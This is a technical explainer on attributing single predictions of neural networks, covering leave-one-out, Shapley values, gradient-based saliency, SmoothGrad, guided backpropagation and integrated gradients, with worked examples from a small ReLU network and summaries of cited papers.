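# Explaining single predictions of neural networks: Taylor approximations, saliency masks and attention

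## What an explanation of a single prediction is

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, a doctor may want to know why a neural network flagged a scan, or a bank customer why the bank's model refused them a loan. Most local explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The features can be pixels, words or the columns of a table. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image or as highlighted text.

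Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use a Titanic passenger as an example. A simple classifier gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for all of the increase. Travelling in third class lowers her predicted chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

A global explanation, by contrast, describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. For a linear model the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same, since one set of coefficients relates features to prediction for every input. Complex models can't be summarised so briefly, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that the relation is easier to describe for a single input. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine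 Learning Models*, add that near one input a few features may determine the prediction, in the best case linearly. Such an explanation may not hold for other inputs, so an account of why one applicant was refused a loan may not apply to the next.

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) separates black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which also use the model's internal structure. Two popular black-box methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. White-box methods compute the explanation from the network's gradients, layers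 or attention weights. Outside users of a commercial model often lack access to these, but having it can save a lot of computation. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, testing each pixel separately takes 50,176 extra runs of the network, while one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

### Score, gradient and reference input

An attribution explains a single number, the score. A network that sorts images into classes computes one raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is usually the logit of the class of interest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets this logit as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. With logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the standard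 conversion gives "cat" a probability of 88%. If some detail of the image raises the "dog" logit to 2, the probability of "cat" falls to 50% even though its own logit is unchanged.

The gradient gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. For the linear function 3x1 − 2x2, it is (3, −2) at every input. Neural networks are not linear, because their layers multiply the inputs by weights, add the results and pass each sum through a simple nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When z is negative, a small change in z does not change the output, so the gradient through that unit is zero.

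Defining a contribution requires something to compare the input with, called the reference input or baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to choose it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they used an image of all zeros because zero is the background. For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

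Given a reference input, the most direct way to measure a feature's effect on the score is leave-one-out, which means replacing only that feature with its reference value, running the network again and recording how far the score falls.

contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

The same procedure is called occlusion when applied to patches of an image. A practical weakness is that a photograph with a grey square in the middle is an odd input for a network. Samek and colleagues mention filling the hole with plausible content from a generative model as one remedy.

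### A network with one ReLU

Leave-one-out has a deeper weakness too, and a very small network is enough to expose it. Shrikumar and colleagues draw one with two inputs and a single ReLU:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

For non-negative inputs, f is the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2, so the score rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays constant. For example, f could be a classifier of film reviews in which x1 marks the word "superb" and x2 the word "brilliant", and either word is enough for a fully positive score. The reference input is (0, 0), a review containing neither word, and there are four cases.

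| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | ReLU | score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the score is 1. The leave-one-out value of x1 is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and that of x2 is also 0. But removing both features lowers the score to 0, so together they account for all of it. The gradient at (1, 1) is also zero, so it doesn't reflect this joint effect either.

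Three ways of measuring how much each feature contributed give different answers. Leave-one-out gives each feature 0, which accounts for none of the score of 1. Adding each feature by itself to the reference input gives each 1, for a total of 2. The third way is to add the features one after the other. The first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2, even though adding or removing a whole feature never changes this score by 1/2. This average is the Shapley value, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP. It has completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference input.

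The same problem appears when the inputs are less evenly matched. At (0.8, 0.6) the score is again 1. Removing x1 lowers it by 0.4 and removing x2 lowers it by 0.2. These leave-one-out values sum to 0.6, but removing both inputs lowers the score by 1, to 0.

### What would change the output and what produced it

Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe the same difficulty with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so a method that hides one value at a time assigns both an importance of zero. They call this an incorrect explanation. That seems too strong, because zero is correct if the question is whether the result would have been different without that value, and wrong only if the question is what brought the result about.

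Philosophers have long distinguished the two. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall separates dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause, from production, where the cause helps to bring the effect about. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies one of Hall's cases to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The shattering does not depend on either rock individually, yet few people would accept that neither rock broke the bottle. In the small network, the sum only has to reach 1, and each input likewise supplies that much by itself. The score rises because the ReLU's output drops from 1 at the reference input to 0 at (1, 1). *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a forerunner of *Learning Important Features*, makes the general point that a ReLU can carry information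 even when its output is 0.

Which question matters depends on who needs the answer. Suppose f is the score for refusing a loan, x1 marks an existing debt and x2 marks a certain postcode. The applicant wants to know what would change the decision. For her, the debt's leave-one-out value of zero is exactly right, because paying off the debt alone will not get her the loan. The postcode's value is also zero, which would badly mislead an auditor checking whether the model uses postcodes, because the model refuses a debt-free applicant from that postcode, since f(0, 1) = 1.

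It is unclear how often real networks behave like the extreme case. Mueller, who writes about components inside networks rather than input features, notes that redundancy is common in trained networks but concedes that nobody had yet shown strictly simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. He writes that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. If so, leave-one-out will more often understate a contribution than miss it entirely.

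Testing every combination of features does not produce one number per feature. Someone still has to choose a rule for dividing the joint effect among the features, even for the small network, where the full table of results has only four rows. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, which is why Štrumbelj and Kononenko use sampling.

The central claim of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods whose attributions add up to a total, is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The user must choose, among other things, what the input is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent. The choice of comparison can change the attributions substantially, as "1 OR 1" shows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compare the result with its average over all four possible inputs, which is 3/4, so only 1/4 is left to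 explain and each value receives 1/8. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the same division rule on the same four results gives each feature 1/2. Both pairs of numbers are correct for their own comparison, and a reader who does not know which comparison was made cannot interpret either. Sarpong and Commey therefore want authors to report these choices along with the attribution. Once the choices are fixed, there is a right answer to compute, so attributions are not arbitrary.

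### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be based on a well-posed question and still misrepresent what the model computes, for instance because the method approximates badly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, while plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate them and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's use of race or gender from its users.

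An explanation can help people without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For example, if a review classifier has learned to respond to the name of a popular director, a map that correctly highlights the name looks like a fault in the method, while one that highlights "superb" is plausible but wrong. Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the input or the model and compare the results with what the explanation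 implies.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it.

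### Taylor expansions, masks and attention weights

Three families of methods look for the answer inside the network. The largest rests on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point r by its value there plus a correction for each feature:

f(x) ≈ f(r) + g1 × (x1 − r1) + g2 × (x2 − r2) + …

Here g1, g2 and so on are the entries of the gradient at r, and each product is treated as one feature's contribution. Samek and colleagues observe that a feature gets a large contribution only if it differs from its reference value and the score is sensitive to it. The approximation is exact for a linear function but can be poor for a deep network, so later methods add up many small steps between the reference input and the actual one, or expand the network one layer at a time.

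A saliency mask gives each input feature a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that feature to keep. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to meet a goal, such as finding a small region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. Because a mask can remove several features together, it can detect the joint effect of x1 and x2 that leave-one-out misses.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and produces a vector, its hidden state, after each element. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a position's attention weight is its share of that average, between 0 and 1. Because the network already computes these weights to make its prediction, many researchers treated them as a ready-made explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other.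 A large weight means that a position contributed heavily to the average, but the score may still barely depend on that position.

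## Gradients as explanations: the first-order expansion at the input

The simplest explanation in the Taylor family expands the score around the input itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an image classifier with a linear score:

S(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel, w · x is the sum w1x1 + w2x2 + …, and b is a constant. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, but its score is still roughly linear close to a particular image x0. Near x0, the formula holds approximately if w is the gradient of the score at x0 and b is the constant that makes both sides equal at x0.

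One backward pass through the network gives w. For a grey image, the saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry. A colour image has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. A pixel with entries 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7.

The bright pixels in such a map are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. They tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs, using a network trained only on class labels and a colour-based segmentation step that extended the bright spots to whole objects. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method had more supervision than class labels. So the maps carry information about where the object is. But Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution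 Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, caution about a related kind of map that locating the object does not necessarily explain why the network gave its output.

Using gradients as explanations is an older idea. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took the gradient of the class probability for classifiers other than neural networks and kept the signs of its components. One of their classifiers separates the iris species versicolor from two others. Its gradients show that a setosa flower differs from versicolor by its smaller petals and a virginica flower by its larger ones, which a single global weight for petal size could not express. Another model predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. An epoxide group usually makes mutations more likely, and the corresponding gradient was positive for most compounds but just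 below zero for almost all steroids. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, but nobody had built that knowledge into the method.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, not how much each feature contributes to it. For the linear score 3x1 − 2x2 at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, −2), so the score is more sensitive to x1. But x2 contributes −20 to the score of −17, and x1 contributes only 3. Multiplying each gradient entry by the feature's value, a method called gradient times input, gives these contributions.

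Setting feature i to zero changes it by −xi, so the first-order expansion predicts that the score will fall by gi × xi, where gi is the feature's gradient entry. For a nonlinear network, this product is only an estimate of the actual fall. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, compare gradient times input to occlusion because the product approximates leave-one-out with zero as the reference value.

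The small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows when the estimate works.

| input | score f | gradient | gradient times input | constant b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |

At (0.3, 0.3) the two products add up to the score of 0.6. At (1, 1) both are zero, although the score is higher, because the network has two linear regions. A linear region is a set of inputs over which a ReLU network behaves as one fixed linear function. Here the function is x1 + x2 up to a sum of 1, and the constant 1 beyond it. Within any linear region, gradient times input adds up to the score minus the constant term b, and at (1, 1) b is the whole score. This is called saturation. The inputs have already had their full effect, so small changes in them don't change the score.

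A ReLU network without added constants (biases) has b = 0 in every linear region, so the gradient-times-input values always add up to the network's score. Sarpong and Commey note that for such networks the method matches one version of relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Most networks do have biases, including the small one.

Baehrens and colleagues also encountered zero gradients. In their example, one class forms a cluster between two clusters of the other class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. They suggest using second derivatives, which identify the direction in which the probability falls fastest but not whether left or right matters more. This helps at a rounded peak but not on a plateau such as the one around (1, 1), where the second derivatives are also zero.

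Multiplying the gradient by the input also causes problems. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, the product is 0 at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which can make the map look sharper without adding information about the network. The gradient itself describes the effect of small changes, which mean little for a feature that is either present or absent. For example, if x1 is 1 when a review contains the word "superb" and 0 otherwise, no review has x1 = 0.3. Covert and Lee therefore recommend gradient methods only for continuous features.

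### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues concede that such a map may be accurate, because the network might depend on scattered pixels, but they conjecture that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to matter.

This is plausible because the gradient jumps whenever a small change in the image switches one of the network's ReLUs on or off, moving the image into a new linear region. Suppose a score is the sum of a line with slope 1 and a zigzag whose segments are 0.001 wide and alternate between slopes of +3 and −3. The zigzag never changes the score by more than 0.003, but the gradient is 4 at one point and −2 at another 0.001 away. Averaged over many segments, the gradient is 1, the slope of the overall trend.

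To look for such jumps, Smilkov and colleagues moved from one photograph to another that people cannot tell apart from it, and recorded the gradient for a single pixel along the way. It changed a great deal, while the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

smoothed gradient at x = average of the gradients at x + noise1, x + noise2, …, x + noisen

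They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed a similar average over a small cube around the input to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

SmoothGrad reduces fluctuations in the gradient but does little about saturation. At (1, 1) in the small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature moves about 7.9% of the copies into the region where x1 + x2 is below 1. The gradient for each feature is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere, so SmoothGrad gives each feature about 0.079. This value depends almost entirely on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the top of the recommended range, each feature gets about 0.0002. Noise can also make a correct answer worse. At (0.3, 0.3), a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the gradient from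 1 to about 0.71, because some copies land where the gradient is 0.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves explanations is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, but they had no ground truth to compare them with. Coherence is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the noise also introduces error by pushing some copies outside the range of valid inputs, for instance to pixels brighter than white. It attributes up to 12.62% of the noise in SmoothGrad maps to this source. The effect is much larger in the small network because (1, 1) lies at the edge of the valid range. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes about 77% of the copies invalid.

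### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into those that add noise and those that change backpropagation. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are two early methods that change backpropagation. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced deconvolution to show what activates a unit inside a network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs.

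At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes the incoming gradient on if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise passes zero. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and lets a gradient through only if the gradient itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. For three ReLUs the rules give:

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
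| incoming gradient | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| ordinary backpropagation | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| deconvolution | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation. It justifies dropping negative gradients by arguing that they belong to neurons that reduce the activation under study. The resulting pictures were much sharper, but the paper states that neither altered rule computes a true gradient.

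Dropping negative gradients can remove real contributions. In the small network, the score is 1 minus the ReLU's output, so the gradient arriving at the ReLU is −1. At (0.3, 0.3), ordinary backpropagation passes this gradient on, and each feature correctly gets a gradient of 1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both set this gradient to zero, so they give zero for both features at every input. The features raise the score by reducing the ReLU's output, and neither rule can capture that effect.

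In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the sharp pictures are largely copies of the input. They analyse a network with random weights, in which many small filters scan patches of the image and a final layer combines their outputs into logits. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to it, all with non-negative weights because the rule removes the negative ones. A filter responds when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the sum of many such filters resembles the patch. With enough filters, the map approximates the image, whichever class the user asks about. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights cancel and the map is random noise, which is reasonable for a network that has learned nothing. Deconvolution recovers the image only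 if the network also contains max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

In a trained network, the recovery is partial because the learned filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, but in nearly the same way for every class. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. A tiny change to a picture of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. Guided maps also looked much the same when the network's final layers had random weights. Across 10,000 images, ordinary gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than guided or deconvolution maps did.

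This is strong evidence against using the altered rules to explain a classification, because a map that does not depend on the class cannot explain why the network chose that class. It is weaker evidence for the ordinary gradient, because random noise would also differ between classes, and the gradient's maps still differed strongly between classes when all of VGG-16's weights were random.

### Shifting every input by a constant

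Some objections concern changes that leave a model's predictions alone but alter the explanation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant m to every input and adjust the first layer to cancel it. A unit in that layer computes z = w · x + b before its ReLU. The new network receives x + m and has the bias b − w · m, so

w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b = z

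Everything after this step is the same in both networks, including the output and the gradient. But gradient times input differs, because the input is now x + m.

Subtracting 1 from both features in the small network makes them run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The input (0.3, 0.3) becomes (−0.7, −0.7), and the bias inside the ReLU changes from 1 to −1. The ReLU still receives −1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.4, so the score remains 0.6 and the gradient remains (1, 1). But gradient times input changes from 0.3 to −0.7 for each feature, which turns a contribution in favour of the score into one against it.

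Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test with two handwritten-digit classifiers, both with 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. They also showed how to choose a shift that produces any desired map. If s is the desired map and g the gradient, shifting the input x by m = s/g − x makes gradient times input equal to g × (x + m) = s. They used a drawing of a cat as s and limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible, and the explanation of the digit showed a cat.

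Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such methods attribute incorrectly. On a more lenient reading, gradient times input compares the input with zero, and the shift changes what zero stands for. In the original coding of the digits, zero is a black image. In the shifted coding, black is −1 and zero is a white image. As with "1 OR 1", each result may be right for its own comparison. In the small network, moving the reference input from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) along with the data restores 0.3 for each feature. But the cat example shows how badly the method could mislead a reader who does not know what zero means. Kindermans and colleagues mention normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift, but do not regard this as a general solution, because other transformations could still cause the problem.

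Plain gradients pass this test because the two networks have the same weights. They fail a different one.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to the usual choice of the logit as the score. Softmax, the standard conversion of logits into probabilities, computes the probability of class i from the logits f1, f2, … as

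pi = exp(fi) / (exp(f1) + exp(f2) + …)

Adding any function h(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(h(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of h.

An image might have logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 with respect to one pixel. Adding three times the pixel's value to both logits raises these gradients to 3.5 and 3.1. The pixel may then dominate the saliency map for "cat", although it affects the probabilities exactly as before.

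Lerma and Lucas carried out such a change on VGG19, a relative of VGG-16. They added the same term to every logit, a multiple of the activity in the top left corner of a late layer. They then drew maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The maps highlighted the top left corner whether the image showed a football, a maze or a dog. Further training would not remove the fault, because the added term has no effect on the training loss. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could conceivably arise unintentionally, but they modified their network deliberately, as did Srinivas and Fleuret. Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat it as well documented that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes in the prediction. These demonstrations do not establish how large the shared part of the logits is in ordinary networks.

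One solution is to explain a quantity that the added function cannot affect. Lerma and Lucas recommend the probability, and their maps based on it did not change. The logarithm of the probability also works, since its gradient is the gradient of fi minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. For the pixel above, this is about 0.05 both before and after the change. However, Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when generating images typical of a class, because a class can also become more probable when the scores of other classes fall. The gradient of the probability also saturates, falling close to zero when the network is very confident. The difference between two logits avoids this saturation and is unaffected by the added function. Its gradient for the pixel is 0.4 in either version, but it explains only why the network favours "cat" over "dog".

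Another reply is that if logit gradients could be anything, we need to explain why they look meaningful in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical images. They trained versions of a network in which this implied model fitted the data better or worse, then deleted the pixels that each gradient map rated least important and measured how well accuracy held up. Versions with a better fit produced better maps. Their maps even identified the original network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did, which suggests that a good-looking gradient map may partly reflect the data rather than the particular network. However, the hypothesis is not fully convincing for ordinary networks, because the original network's implied model assigned higher likelihood to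 noisy images than to real ones.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients, but they show that gradients of the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, are not safe either. Adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, would remove nearly all of this ripple, but it would not help with the altered cat and dog logits, where the added slope of 3 is the same at every nearby input.

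## Comparing with a reference input: integrated gradients and interactions

The gradient at the input describes the score only near that input. The Taylor expansion around the reference input r uses the gradient at r instead, but its terms miss the part of the change in score that arises because the function curves or because features act together. This part is called the remainder, and it can be the whole change. For example, the function f = x1·x2 rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Its gradient is (x2, x1), which is (0, 0) at the reference input, so each feature gets 0 and the remainder is 1. With the gradient at the input, (1, 1), each feature gets 1, and the total of 2 is too large by 1.

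Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line between the two points. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i

IGi = (xi − ri) × average of gi(r + t(x − r)) over all t from 0 to 1

where gi is the gradient entry for feature i, taken at a point a fraction t of the way along the line. For the product, the gradient at (t, t) is (t, t), which averages 0.5, so each feature gets 0.5.

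The method also deals with saturation. In the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the gradient is (1, 1) over the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 0) over the second half. At (1, 1), each feature therefore gets 0.5, where gradient times input gave 0. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the line reaches the flat region at t = 0.71, and the features get 0.57 and 0.43. The Shapley values are close, at 0.6 and 0.4.

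### Why the attributions add up

These attributions add up to the change in score because of the chain rule. Let h(t) = f(r + t(x − r)) be the score at a fraction t of the way. Its rate of change is

h′(t) = (x1 − r1) × g1 + (x2 − r2) × g2 + …

with the gradient taken at that point. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(r). Integrating the right side gives IG1 + IG2 + …, so completeness holds for any reference input.

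In practice, a program averages the gradient over m points on the line, at t = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. For the product with m = 20, each feature gets 0.525 and the total is 1.05 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(r) and add points if the two differ. This check detects only numerical error, because any division of the total of 1 between the two features would pass it.

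### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could identify the best division. If deleting highly rated pixels barely changes the score, the attribution may be wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to an unnatural image. They therefore required a method to have certain properties, or axioms, in addition to completeness:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference input differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to a feature that the function does not depend on.
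- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference input, they get equal attributions.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity because of saturation. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, fail implementation invariance. They replace gradients with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the networks

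ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

which are equal everywhere. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, while the other two methods give different answers for the two networks.

There is an exception where the line runs along a kink in the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that max(x1, x2) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software returns a number anyway, usually by setting the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. The attribution then depends on how the programmer writes the function. Writing it as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives all the credit to x2, while writing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1. Attributions are also unstable near this line. At (1, 0.99), x1 gets the full score of 1, but at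 (0.99, 1) it gets 0. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that ReLU and max functions can make integrated gradients this sensitive to the input, and that limiting how fast the gradient changes prevents this.

### Is the method unique?

The straight line is one of many paths from the reference input to the input, and completeness holds along all of them. For x1·x2, raising x1 from 0 to 1 first changes nothing, because x2 is still 0. Raising x2 afterwards produces the whole score, so this path attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Averaging the attributions over all paths that raise one feature at a time gives the Shapley values.

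Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms by averaging over many paths. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, which determines the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They called the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

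Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as it stands. Its proof uses a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Network scores can fall as well as rise, so the theorem does not carry over. The theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature ever turns back, but the four axioms also allow paths that loop. For x1·x2, take a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). On this path, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 2. These add up to 1, but x1 gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the score. To exclude such results, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that no attribution may be negative if moving features towards their input values never lowers the score. With this axiom and some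 conditions on the function, the remaining methods are exactly those that use a monotone path or an average over monotone paths.

The second claim is also false. Lerma and Lucas found in 2021 that other paths satisfy symmetry too, because the axiom restricts a method only when two features have equal values. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curved path in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such methods by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. This requirement also covers the shifted digits of Kindermans and colleagues, provided that the reference input shifts with the data.

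They also characterise the method through the Taylor series at the reference input. For a smooth enough function, each term of this series is a product of powers, which integrated gradients divides among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. In x1²·x2 at (1, 1), x1 gets 2/3 and x2 gets 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. So the repaired uniqueness results are sound, but they rest on preferences about how to divide joint effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think one method is unlikely to be best for every purpose.

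### Choosing the reference input

No axiom determines the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could construct an image that looks normal but scores zero, and its peculiarities would affect the attributions.

With a black reference, black pixels get no credit, as with gradient times input, because xi − ri is 0. This can mislead badly when a network detects dark objects on bright backgrounds. Suppose a two-pixel detector has the score (1 − x1) × x2, where x1 is the brightness of the object and x2 that of the background. The input (0, 1) scores 1, but the object's pixel gets no credit.

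| reference input | its score | credit for object | credit for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| white (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| average of both results | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both references have a score of zero and both attributions are complete, but the attributions credit different pixels. The black reference removes the bright background, while the white one removes the dark object.

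Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed the same effect in a real image classifier, Inception V4. With a black reference, the map for a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. When they used another constant colour, pixels of that colour received no attribution instead, even on the main object. They describe a similar problem in medicine, where using zero as the reference for blood sugar gives a reading of zero no attribution, although such a reading would be fatal.

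Other references avoid this problem but have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its broad colours, so pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit and fine detail gets more. Random noise avoids favouring a fixed colour, but some pixels match the photograph by chance, so users need to average over many draws. The image that differs most from the photograph gives every pixel a chance of credit, but it resembles a photographic negative and hardly represents missing information.

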